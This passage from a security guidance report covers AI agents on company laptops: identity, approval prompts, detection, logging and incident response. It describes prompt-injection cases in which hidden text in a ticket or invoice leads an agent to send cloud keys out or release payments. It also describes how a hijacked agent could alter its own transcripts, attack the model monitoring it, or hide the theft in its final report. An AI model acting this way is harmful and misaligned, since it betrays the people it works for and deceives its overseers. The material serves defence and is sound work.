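OAuth 2.0 grants already support basic delegation, and NIST describes newer specifications that would allow finer control. Rich Authorization Requests can express limits on a particular action, and Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original limits along when one agent passes work to another. An OAuth grant can still be too broad. If an employee allows an agent to read, send and delete all their mail, the agent has its own credential but nearly as much access to the mailbox as the employee.

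### NIST's identity tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out ten principles (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require the following. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the company should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. A person should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent's actions should go into a record it can't alter.

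The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do. This matters most after a prompt injection. Instructions in an invoice may lead the model to try to release a payment, but a separate system that doesn't follow those instructions decides whether to permit the payment. NIST considers safeguards inside the model insufficient without controls like these.

Biometric Update explains how the tenets combine against a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. The finance agent is an example, since the criminal can't use the analyst's bank account but the agent can. Four of the measures would work together:

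- Delegation tells the bank which agent is acting and for whom.
- Least privilege leaves out the right to release payments.
- Policy separation keeps the payment rules outside the model.
- Deterministic access decisions mean that the same request always gets the same answer, however persuasive the text behind it was.

According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. NIST plans to test the ideas with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says most respondents to the agency's earlier consultation favoured building on existing standards over replacing them. A company therefore has little reason to wait before giving agents their own accounts, and it can ask its suppliers when they will support finer limits.

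A hijacked agent can misuse every permission it has, even if its identity is valid. At the same conference, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity-verification technology, pointed out that an agent can log in with a valid passkey when nobody has verified what the person wanted it to do. Giving the agent a separate identity makes its actions easier to trace and its access easier to withdraw, but only narrow permissions reduce the damage it can do.

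### What approval prompts catch

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. It works best when the action is rare and the person can tell if it's wrong. If the finance agent tries to email contracts to an unfamiliar address, the analyst has a good chance of stopping it.

Approval prompts work poorly when each step looks normal. In the price-list attack, the agent opened a budget and then a supplier's website, and an analyst might well have approved both. A developer may also be unable to tell what a long command will do. A prompt that lists the 212 files an agent is about to delete and shows that they have no backup gives the user much more information than one that shows only the command.

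Users are less likely to check permission requests carefully when they get many of them. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send so many login notifications that a tired user finally accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't measure how people use agents. Anthropic did measure this, and its account of auto mode reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts.

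Most of the requests behind that figure were probably harmless, so it doesn't show that users were careless 93% of the time. It would be more useful to know how often people approve a harmful request. A company can estimate this by giving its staff a test project that includes a few clearly wrong but harmless requests, such as deleting a dummy folder unrelated to the task. If most staff approve them, the company shouldn't count approval prompts as a strong control in its ratings.

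Attackers can also use prompts to steal information from users. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server request more details from the user during a task, and NIST warns that someone could use it to request a password. Under MCP's rules, servers should not use elicitation for sensitive information, and employees should know never to enter a credential in response to such a request.

IMDA recommends reserving human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments, deleting critical data or sending messages on the company's behalf. The runtime or the outside service should enforce the approval step, since a model can lose or ignore an instruction to ask first. Testers should also reject a request, such as one to delete a folder, and check whether the agent tries to do it another way.

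NIST also mentions letting the user approve a plan once, after which the agent works within it. This suits the finance agent's fixed routine and reduces interruptions. It suits debugging less well, because the agent can't list the steps until it has seen the error.

### Automated approval

An automated check such as Claude Code's auto mode isn't subject to fatigue and can run while the analyst is asleep. Auto mode missed 17% of actions that exceeded an agent's scope and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests.

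The miss rate comes from a small sample of 52 cases, nine of which were misses, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's later changes may also have altered the rate.

Harmful actions are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. At Anthropic's two error rates, the check would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, stop about eight harmful ones and miss about two. An employee who reviewed all the blocks would find that about five out of six were false alarms, and might begin to override them without much thought.

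Among Anthropic's flagged sessions, serious harm was less frequent in auto mode. This gives some reason to prefer automated approval to constant prompts, though the comparison wasn't a controlled test. An employee could also review the actions that the automated check allows, but their failures won't be independent, because a vague "go ahead" can lead both the employee and the check to accept the same mistake.

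For most companies, it makes sense to have an automated check handle routine actions, a person review the few that would be hard to reverse, and fixed rules block anything the agent should never do. The finance agent should never release a payment, so the bank should refuse the request without review by the model or the analyst.

### Matching controls to threats

A company that can't do everything at once should start by limiting credentials, write access and outgoing connections. These limits still work after an attacker or a mistake has misled the model, and most companies already have some of the tools. The costs below are relative judgements for a company with a few hundred laptops.

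| Control | Threats it reduces | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine or virtual machine | Bad skills; theft or deletion of the employee's files | High: extra systems to run and update | Shared folders, internal network access and the agent's own accounts |
| Process sandbox or container | Changes outside the project; hostile scripts | Low to medium: some tasks stop working | Kernel flaws, readable secrets and tools that run outside |
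| Separate operating-system account | Access to private files; unclear local logs | Low | Files open to all users, and the network |
| Network allowlist with a proxy | Data theft; contact with an attacker's server | Medium: someone has to update the list | Uploads to approved services |
| Read-only access | Accidental deletion; unwanted messages and payments | Low for summaries, high for jobs that change files | Theft of anything the agent can read |
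| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Reuse of stolen keys; borrowed credentials | Medium: some services don't support them | Misuse before the credential expires |
| Secrets held by a proxy | Theft of keys by skills or injected instructions | Medium to high: the company has to build or buy it | Any request the proxy allows |
| Delegated agent identity | Shared logins; excess authority | Medium, and limited by what services support | Harmful actions within the agent's permissions |
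| Human approval | Payments, deletions and messages that look wrong | Low to set up, but it takes staff time every day | Habitual approval and harmful steps that look normal |
| Automated approval | Routine actions outside the agent's scope | Low if the product includes it | Missed cases, especially after vague permission |

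## Detecting, stopping and recovering from an agent incident

A security team also needs a way to notice when an agent misuses the access it still has, and a rehearsed way to stop the agent.

### Why EDR has difficulty

EDR usually catches an intruder by detecting an unfamiliar program or odd behavior from a familiar one. A hijacked agent may show neither sign, because the company approved the program, the credentials are valid, and developers normally read settings files and upload code. Microsoft warns that when an attacker uses an OpenClaw agent's credentials through ordinary services, the activity often resembles legitimate automation.

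*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's detection system, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a Jira ticket. The agent then reads the user's SSH keys and contacts a website. EDR can record the file access and the connection but not the request, so it can't identify either action as outside the task. The same actions might be harmless if the user had asked the agent to set up access to a new server.

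Stricter rules about behaviour don't solve this. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves the same way but talks to a service unrelated to AI. For instance, a software installer also keeps a connection open to a remote server while it runs commands, so a rule that looks only for that pattern will flag both the installer and the agent.

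EDR can still help narrow the search. Microsoft has published queries that find OpenClaw starting a command shell or a download tool. Agents do this routinely, so Microsoft advises analysts to look first at cases where the new process also accesses stored credentials, installs packages or contacts an unusual destination. These queries would miss file edits and web requests that an agent makes inside its own process, because those actions start no shell.

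### What each log reveals

Suppose hidden text in a ticket leads a coding agent to copy a cloud key from a settings file and send it to an attacker, who then uses it. No single log would contain the whole story:

| Log | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and EDR | The agent opened the settings file and connected to an outside address | The developer's request and the hidden text |
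| Network or proxy | The laptop sent data to an unfamiliar address | The data itself, unless the proxy can decrypt it |
| Identity provider | Logins, new tokens and new OAuth grants | Use of a cloud key that doesn't require a login |
| Agent | The request, the ticket's text, and each tool call with its result | What the attacker did with the key afterwards |
| Cloud service | Someone used the key from an unfamiliar address | How that person got the key |

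The cloud service's log is especially valuable because the agent doesn't write it. An opinion article in TechRadar, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, recommends checking the agent's account of what it did against the logs of the systems it acted on. Those logs are also available when a vendor hosts the agent and holds its transcripts.

### The minimum record

To connect these logs, the company needs a record that follows each request through to its effect. For the stolen key, it could look like this:

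| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who or what started the task, and the exact wording | Developer: "Fix the bug in ticket 4127" |
| Content read | Source, time and hash, with a copy of anything from outside | Ticket 4127, including its hidden text |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments, result, and whether the runtime allowed it | Call 12: open the settings file; allowed |
| Credential | An identifier and the account it belongs to, never the secret | The developer's code-hosting token, used to read the repository |
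| Effect | What changed or left, confirmed by another system where possible | Proxy log: 2 KB sent to an outside address |

Each entry also needs the same session number, the device, the agent's version and a timestamp from a synchronised clock. Refused calls should also be recorded, since a run of them may be the earliest sign of trouble.

Uber's sensor collects the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, MCP calls with their results, and the MCP servers and packages installed on the machine. That list doesn't include the credential used for each action. A proxy that adds credentials to the agent's requests is a good place to record them, because it has both the credential and the agent's identity. If an outside service can't store the session number, investigators have to match entries by time and account, which works poorly when the employee and the agent share a login.

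Records this detailed can contain customer data, passwords and an employee's private questions. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a tension between keeping this evidence and protecting the sensitive information in it. A reasonable compromise is to let analysts search a basic record of times, tool names, credential identifiers and hashes, and to keep full prompts and file contents in a restricted store with secrets removed. For an internal file, the hash and location are often enough because the company has the original. For a web page or ticket, the company needs its own copy because the attacker can edit the original later. Employees should also know what the company records. Canale and Soulis's detector shows users a notice they must acknowledge, and a company could do the same when it turns on logging.

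Many companies delete logs after 90 days, which may be too soon. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents caused a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. Keeping the basic record for a year would cover delays like these. A company can delete the full contents sooner, unless an investigation or a lawsuit requires them.

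An agent running under the employee's account can usually edit its own transcripts. Uber's sensor collects them once an hour, so an agent could alter almost an hour of evidence before the sensor copies it. It is safer to send each entry immediately to a store outside the laptop, where the agent's account can add records but not change or delete them. A network gateway is another source of evidence outside the agent's reach. Li, Hu and colleagues found gateways easier to implement than an endpoint sensor, but say that gateways capture less context and don't work with streamed responses.

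### Tests of detection

ADR, Uber's system, uses a language model to screen every event in the agent transcripts. A second model, with access to the tools' source code and the company's policies, examines whatever looks suspicious. Li, Hu and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 of which contained attacks. It detected 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three existing guardrail systems for agents raised up to 40 false alarms on the same tasks.

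That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. Uber's system processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, so if those sessions resembled the test tasks, a 1% rate would mean about 100 false alarms daily. ADR missed a third of the attacks partly because Uber chose to keep false alarms low. On AgentDojo, ADR detected every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks, but 67% is the more cautious detection rate to plan with, given CAISI's experience with stronger attacks on AgentDojo.

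Uber has used ADR for more than ten months on over 7,200 machines. ADR found hundreds of credentials that had reached systems outside the company, which is good evidence that it finds real problems. The live results can't show how many attacks it missed.

Canale and Soulis tested their open-source Windows detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every behavioural twin (a harmless program that behaves like an agent). Their detector, which also identifies the service a program connects to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. It missed agents inside Windows Subsystem for Linux and detected an intermittent agent in about one scan in three. The test provides little evidence about recognising hijacked agents because it only measured whether the detector could find agents.

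Both teams tested systems they had built themselves, and neither tested a commercial EDR product. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports broader agreement among workshop participants that endpoint, network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, but this is expert opinion rather than measurement. Independent tests of EDR against hijacked agents seem scarce. A company can gather some evidence itself by running a harmless version of the ticket attack on a test laptop and checking which alerts appear.

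### The order of response

Once the team suspects an incident, this order limits the damage while keeping most of the evidence:

1. Stop the agent and every process it started, and disable any scheduled jobs that could restart it. Suspending a process is better than ending it if the EDR product allows this, because ending it erases the contents of its working memory.
2. Revoke every token and key the agent could reach, working from a different computer. Include OAuth grants, API keys, SSH keys and logged-in browser sessions, and look for new credentials that the agent or an attacker has created.
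3. Isolate the laptop with the EDR function that blocks all connections except the security team's. Leave it switched on.
4. Preserve the working memory first, then the agent's transcripts, saved notes, settings, skills and scheduled jobs. Export the logs held by outside services before they expire.
5. Determine what the agent read and sent, following each tool call to its effect. Check whether other agents read the same hostile content.
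6. Rebuild the laptop from a clean image, issue new credentials and restore only files that someone has reviewed.

Responders should stop the agent before revoking its tokens, because an agent that gets a login error may look for another credential, as in Anthropic's case. Two responders can revoke the tokens and isolate the laptop at the same time. A lone responder should usually revoke the tokens before isolating the laptop, since isolation doesn't prevent an attacker from using a key they have already copied.

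Closing the application may leave an MCP server or a command running in the background, and a scheduled job can restart the agent. Changing the employee's password doesn't revoke most API keys or SSH keys, and it may not end every existing session. Microsoft warns that an attacker can also keep control through new OAuth consents, changed agent tasks and tools left permanently approved. The TechRadar article adds published packages, changes to code repositories and notes left for other agents, which wiping the laptop would not remove.

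Restoring too much during the rebuild can reintroduce the problem. According to Microsoft, a backup of the entire .openclaw folder includes credentials, while a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder omits them. The workspace backup is therefore safer to restore, once someone has reviewed it.

Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents recommends observing the system for a period after each stage of a fix, because a single test can't verify a system whose behaviour varies. If an attack originally worked on one run in five, it would fail in a single test 80% of the time even with no repair. The team would need 14 clean runs to bring the chance of this misleading result below 5%. A fixed control, such as a blocked address, is easier to check because a direct attempt to reach the address should fail every time.

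### A timed exercise

A team can rehearse the ticket attack on a test laptop with dummy data. The incident and times below are invented. Before the exercise, the team puts a decoy cloud key, known as a canary, beside the working one in the settings file. No legitimate job uses the decoy, so any attempt to use it should raise an alert.

| Time | Event or target | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The developer asks the agent to fix the bug in the ticket | The ticket contains hidden instructions |
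| 14:06 | The agent sends both keys to an outside address and creates a job for 02:00 | Its final message mentions only the bug |
| 14:11 | Someone tries the decoy, and the team gets an alert | EDR has raised no alarm |
| 14:16 | The team suspends the agent's processes and disables the job | The developer has closed the editor, but an MCP server is still running |
| 14:21 | The team revokes the working key, the code-hosting token and open sessions | The developer suggests changing a password instead |
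| 14:26 | The team isolates the laptop | The stolen key also worked from elsewhere |
| 14:30–15:15 | The team preserves memory and logs | The local transcript has a gap, but the copy on the log server is complete |
| 15:15–17:00 | The team traces what the agent read and sent | At 16:00 it learns that the attacker created a second key at 14:09 |
| Next day | The team rebuilds the laptop and tests the controls | The hidden text is still in the ticket |

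The stolen key worked for 15 minutes, from 14:06 to 14:21. The attacker's second key worked for almost two hours because the team revoked only the credentials it knew about. Searching for new keys at 14:21 would have found the second one, so the team should add that check to its written instructions and time it in the next exercise. If the team had relied on the developer closing the editor, the scheduled job would have restarted the agent at 02:00.

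The agent also sent the keys five minutes before anyone received an alert, so faster responders could not have prevented the theft. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. The company could set the decoy's alert to automatically suspend the agent and revoke its credentials. A false alarm would interrupt a developer's work, but this would be rare because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to touch the decoy.

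### The October 2026 practices

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October cover much of this sequence, but for a different setting. Their title is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, and The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that they particularly concern "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Most of the ten practices carry over to company laptops with some changes. The middle column below draws on the National Law Review's account:

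| Practice | What an AI laboratory should do | Use on company laptops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Restrict access and build ways to stop agents; guard against copying of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Carries over, though weights matter only if the company hosts a model |
| 2. Readiness | Run drills, score severity and get leadership's approval before training runs or tests | Carries over, with approval for each type of agent |
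| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, runtime, host and network, and place canaries | Carries over, with identity and cloud logs added |
| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from logs and attack the monitors in tests | Carries over |
| 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, training checkpoints, logs and rejected calls | Keep the logs, and record the vendor's model version |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials | Carries over |
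| 7. Recovery | Rebuild, test the controls and replay the incident, without training the model to hide its behaviour | Carries over, except for the training advice |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised | Carries over, and contracts should require vendors to do the same |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then share agent-specific details voluntarily | Legal duties apply as usual; further sharing is optional |
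| 10. Public | Share details where appropriate | Optional for most companies |

The fourth practice includes a warning that an agent's output may contain an attack aimed at the language model monitoring it. Uber's system has this risk because its models read the transcripts of agents that may already have been hijacked. The practices also call for policies on shutting agents down when monitoring fails. A shutdown is sensible for an agent working alone overnight, but a company may prefer a warning when an employee is supervising the work.

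The TechRadar article criticises the monitoring practice for omitting identity records, OAuth grants and API tokens. This is a serious gap for companies, whose agents do much of their work through online accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, the document does refer to separate NIST and CISA guidance on protecting identity tokens. The article also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, but the first steps of the response are the same either way.

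The practices are voluntary and aren't legal guidance, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The lawyers also recommend involving counsel in investigations where appropriate, because the practices don't address how to keep incident reports legally privileged.

### What NIST IR 8621 would change

NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises NIST's workshop, held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and sets out plans for guidance with a wider audience. The main change would be to SP 800-61, NIST's general incident-response guidance. Its current version is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) says SP 800-61 is for incident response teams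 in every organisation.

Part A of the planned two-part version would cover attacks such as the theft of the cloud key, and the possible Part B could cover accidents such as the deletion of Summer Yue's email. MeriTalk reports that NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, to cover AI telemetry, the origin of data and models, and forensic evidence. Separate work would examine how to trace an AI system's actions and share technical evidence between organisations.

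The report sets no deadlines for any of this. A company writing its response plan now can use the 2025 guidance and add the October practices that suit its laptops. At its next contract renewal, it can also ask for audit rights, incident notification and commitments to provide evidence. ExecutiveGov notes that vendors may control the technical records an investigation needs, and that workshop participants wanted these terms in contracts. If an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the company may need those terms to get the full transcript.

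## Applying the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

After a security team has listed its agents, rated the threats, chosen controls and rehearsed an incident, it still has to explain the result to directors, auditors and customers, many of whom won't know what an MCP server is. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 provides a shared vocabulary, and working through it can also reveal something the team forgot.

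The CSF has six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and responsibility, and Identify covers understanding the company's current risks. Protect covers safeguards, Detect covers finding possible attacks, and Respond and Recover cover what happens afterwards. The functions are divided into categories, and the categories into a total of 106 subcategories. The codes follow this structure, so ID.AM-02 is the second subcategory of Asset Management (AM), a category within Identify (ID).

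Every subcategory states an outcome and leaves the choice of controls to the company. For example, PR.AA-05 requires access permissions to follow the principle of least privilege, which a company could achieve with a sandbox, a separate account or a narrower token. This is why a framework published in February 2024 can apply to agents that didn't exist then. The drawback is that a company can decide for itself what counts as achieving an outcome, and a policy document may satisfy a lenient assessor. For agents, an assessor should ask for evidence from the laptops.

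### Govern and Identify

These five subcategories matter most in the first two functions. The outcomes are paraphrases.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What it should mean for agents | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02 | People know their responsibilities for cybersecurity risk, and the company enforces them | A named person answers for each agent's actions | Pick five agents from EDR records and ask their owners what each one can reach |
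| GV.SC-07 | The company understands and monitors supplier risks throughout the relationship | Suppliers include the model provider and the publishers of skills and MCP servers | The last supplier change that affected an agent, and the company's response |
| ID.AM-02 | The company keeps inventories of the software, services and systems it manages | The inventory covers add-ons and unapproved agents too | A week of EDR records from 20 random laptops, compared with the inventory |
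| ID.AM-03 | The company keeps an up-to-date picture of its authorised data flows | The picture shows where each agent may send data | Proxy logs from one agent session, compared with the diagram |
| ID.RA-07 | The company assesses, records and tracks changes and exceptions | A new model, tool, credential or schedule leads to a new rating | Dates of the last three model updates, with the tests that followed |

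The wording of ID.AM-02 leaves a loophole. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft NIST guide by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), gives it as "Inventories of software, services, and systems managed by the organization are maintained". An agent that an employee installed without permission is arguably not "managed by the organization", so a company could list its 300 approved agents, ignore thousands of others and claim to have achieved the outcome. An assessor should reject that reading, because an attacker can hijack an unapproved agent just as easily as an approved one.

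GV.SC-07 has a similar problem with suppliers. A company has a contract with its model provider, but usually none with the publisher of a skill. It can't demand incident notices or audit rights from the publisher, so it has to rely on its own review of each version instead.

For ID.AM-03, Megas and colleagues suggest dividing network traffic into four groups: traffic from employees, ordinary automated processes, the company's AI tools, and outside sources. This is hard on a laptop where the agent uses the employee's account and browser, because the agent's traffic looks the same as the employee's. A company can separate the two if agents have their own identities or send their traffic through their own proxy.

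### Protect

| Subcategory | Outcome | What it should mean for agents | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05 | The company sets, enforces and reviews access permissions, with least privilege and separation of duties | An agent has only the access its job needs, and can't approve its own work | A tester uses the agent's credentials to attempt three forbidden actions |
| PR.PS-05 | The company prevents people from installing or running unauthorised software | The rule covers skills, MCP servers and hooks | A tester tries to install a harmless, unlisted skill on a standard laptop |
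| PR.DS-11 | The company creates, protects, maintains and tests backups | Backups include unfinished work, and agents can't alter them | A tester deletes a dummy folder from the agent's account, then restores it |

Separation of duties means one person can't complete a sensitive action alone. Agents can defeat this without anyone intending it. Suppose a company requires two approvals for every code change, and a developer's coding agent writes the change. If a reviewing agent then approves it under a colleague's account, the log lists two people, though perhaps neither read the code. The assessor should pick some recent changes and ask which approvals came from a person.

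Backups belong under the Protect function because the company has to make them before anything goes wrong. A nightly backup of the company's code repository may satisfy an auditor, but it wouldn't have saved the Mergify developer's work, which existed only on the laptop.

### Detect, Respond and Recover

| Subcategory | Outcome | What it should mean for agents | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
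| DE.CM-09 | The company monitors hardware, software, runtime environments and their data for possible harm | Monitoring connects an agent's actions to the request behind them | Trace one file change back to the request and everything the agent had read |
| DE.AE-08 | The company declares an incident when events meet its criteria | The criteria include harm by an authorised agent with no attacker | Give the duty analyst the facts of the Yue case and ask whether it qualifies |
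| RS.MI-01 | The company contains incidents | Staff can stop an agent and revoke its credentials from another machine | Times from the last exercise |
| RS.AN-03 | The company establishes what happened and the root cause | The analysis can distinguish a planted instruction from an error | An exercise report that identifies the text or fault responsible |
| RC.RP-03 | The company checks backups and other restoration material before using it | Someone reviews agent memory, skills and settings before restoring them | A signed list of what staff restored and what they left out |

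DE.AE-08 needs the biggest change. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the incident definitions in SP 800-61 and FISMA, the US law on federal information security, don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If a company's incident criteria mention only unauthorised access, an analyst could watch an approved agent delete a customer database and correctly conclude that no incident has occurred. Adding significant harm from authorised software to the criteria would fix this.

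Assessors have no accepted standard for how much agent monitoring is enough to meet DE.CM-09. In AI 800-4, a March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) describes repeated calls for further guidance. Until that guidance exists, a successful trace of one real agent action is better evidence than a list of the logs a company collects.

An assessor can also check whether the response plan is older than the agents. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event in May, Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their plans. EDR records show roughly when agents first appeared on the laptops. If the plan was last revised before then, it has not been updated to account for them.

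### A profile for 500 laptops

A company uses the CSF by writing a current profile of the outcomes it achieves now and a target profile of the outcomes it wants to achieve. The difference between the two becomes a work plan.

Suppose a software company allows coding agents on its 500 developer laptops. A scan finds agents on 310 of them. The company and its figures are fictional, and it has given itself six months to reach these targets:

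| Outcome | Current state | Gap | Measurable target | Owner | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02, responsibility | 180 of the 310 laptops have an owner recorded for every agent | Nobody answers for some agents on 130 laptops | An owner for every agent within five working days of discovery | Head of engineering | Medium |
| ID.AM-02, inventory | The inventory lists agents on 240 laptops | 70 laptops are missing | The inventory matches at least 95% of the laptops found by each weekly scan | IT asset manager | High |
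| PR.AA-05, permissions | Agents use developers' own long-lived tokens | A hijacked agent can do anything its developer can | No agent can use a production credential, and every agent token expires within a day | Identity team | High |
| PR.PS-05, software | The company controls programs but not add-ons | 45 laptops have add-ons from public marketplaces | An unlisted test skill fails to load on 20 of 20 random laptops | Endpoint team | High |
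| PR.DS-11, backups | The company backs up only code that developers have uploaded | Unfinished work has no copy | Hourly copies outside the agent's reach, and a monthly restore test that takes under 30 minutes | IT operations | Medium |
| DE.CM-09, monitoring | EDR runs on all 500 laptops, but nobody collects agent logs | Analysts can't see what an agent was asked to do | Logs from 95% of laptops with agents reach an outside store within five minutes | Security operations | Medium |
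| RS.MI-01, containment | The last exercise took 47 minutes | An attacker has too long to use stolen keys | Under 15 minutes in two exercises, one of them at night | Incident lead | High |
| RC.RP-03, restoration | Staff restore each developer's whole home folder | A planted instruction could return with it | Every rebuild has a record of who reviewed the agent's files | IT operations | Low |

The inventory is a high priority because the company can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. Restoration is a low priority because it matters only after an incident, and the company can improve it by changing one page of instructions.

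A target is less useful when progress toward it is measured inaccurately. The inventory lists 240 of the 310 laptops on which the scan found agents, or 77%, but the scan may have missed some. To estimate how many, the endpoint team could secretly install ten harmless test agents of different kinds and run the scan again. If the scan finds eight, it may be finding only about 80% of the real agents. The true number of laptops with agents would then be closer to 388, and the inventory would cover about 62% of them. Ten test agents give only a rough estimate, and they have to resemble the agents developers install.

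The test of 20 laptops is also weak evidence that every laptop has the setting. Even if the skill fails to load on every one of the 20, the setting could still be missing from about one laptop in seven across the company. The company should therefore use the manual test to confirm that the setting works, and also check centrally that all 500 laptops have it.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

A group of organisations with a common concern can share a profile, which NIST calls a Community Profile. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of one for AI as Internal Report 8596, the guide by Megas and colleagues. It covers all 106 subcategories and has three focus areas:

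- **Secure** covers protecting the company's own AI systems, including the agents on its laptops.
- **Defend** covers using AI for security work, such as Uber's use of language models to review agent transcripts.
- **Thwart** covers resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

Some threats fall into more than one area. The Nx malware falls under Thwart because it used AI to search its victims' computers, and under Secure because the AI belonged to the victims.

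Each subcategory has a proposed priority in each area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational. Megas and colleagues stress that foundational doesn't mean low, and that a company should consider every subcategory. They call the ratings subjective and expect companies to change them to suit their own risks. The ratings also don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. These are the ratings for the Govern and Identify outcomes above and for PR.AA-05:

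| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Make a person responsible for an AI system's actions |
| GV.SC-07 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Monitor models, data and interfaces from suppliers |
| ID.AM-02 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Include agents, keys, integrations and permissions |
| ID.AM-03 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Separate AI traffic from other traffic |
| ID.RA-07 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Record every change, since small ones can have unpredictable effects |
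| PR.AA-05 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Give agents their own permissions, limited to their role |

The fictional company rated its inventory higher than the draft does, which is reasonable because 70 of its laptops have agents it hasn't recorded.

Megas and colleagues warn that systems built on language models can sometimes execute arbitrary code, and that someone could manipulate them into doing so. They point out that an agent may have access to data or tools that its user normally wouldn't, and they recommend a unique, traceable identity for each AI system. For incidents, they advise reducing the model's access, examining its logs and restoring a stable version. A company that buys its agents can do the first two, but it depends on the vendor for an earlier version of the model.

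Some of the most useful advice is easy to miss because it appears under Defend. For ID.AM-02, the Secure column contains only "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" and a note that embedded AI can be hard to find. The Defend column contains the advice to list agents, keys and permissions, and to treat each agent as carefully as a privileged user. A company whose agents write software could reasonably read only the Secure column and miss this advice, so it should read all three columns.

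Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop that month raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms and for more specific guidance and use cases. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May and has since renamed the project. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The ratings could change considerably before the final version, so a company can use them as a starting point but shouldn't write them into a contract.

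### The planned controls for single agents

The CSF lets companies choose their own controls, and many choose them from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular situation by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. For example, the draft Cyber AI Profile links PR.AA-05 to a group of controls that includes AC-6, which requires least privilege. AC-6 applies to any user or program, but an overlay for agents could specify what least privilege means for a program that chooses its own commands.

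NIST is planning five overlays, one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The single-agent overlay is the one that matters for most company laptops. It would cover tools such as coding assistants and enterprise copilots, according to Digital Health Insights.

NIST has not yet published its control overlay for single-agent AI systems, even as a public draft. It published a concept paper in August 2025. For the January workshop, NIST (2026) prepared an annotated outline of an overview (IR 8605) and the predictive AI overlay (IR 8605A). Predictive AI includes systems that score loan applications, so that outline is of little help with an agent that runs shell commands. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, lists the single-agent overlay among the proposed use cases but offers no text for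 it.

The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with the executive order on Super Intelligence. Until NIST publishes the single-agent overlay, a company can use the SP 800-53 controls listed beside each subcategory in the draft Cyber AI Profile and decide how each control applies to its agents.

### Whether established principles still apply

All of this work assumes that principles written for ordinary software and human users also suit agents. In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers about that assumption in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies in NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5). Commenters widely agreed that agents present new threats, that these threats discourage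 adoption, and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adaptation.

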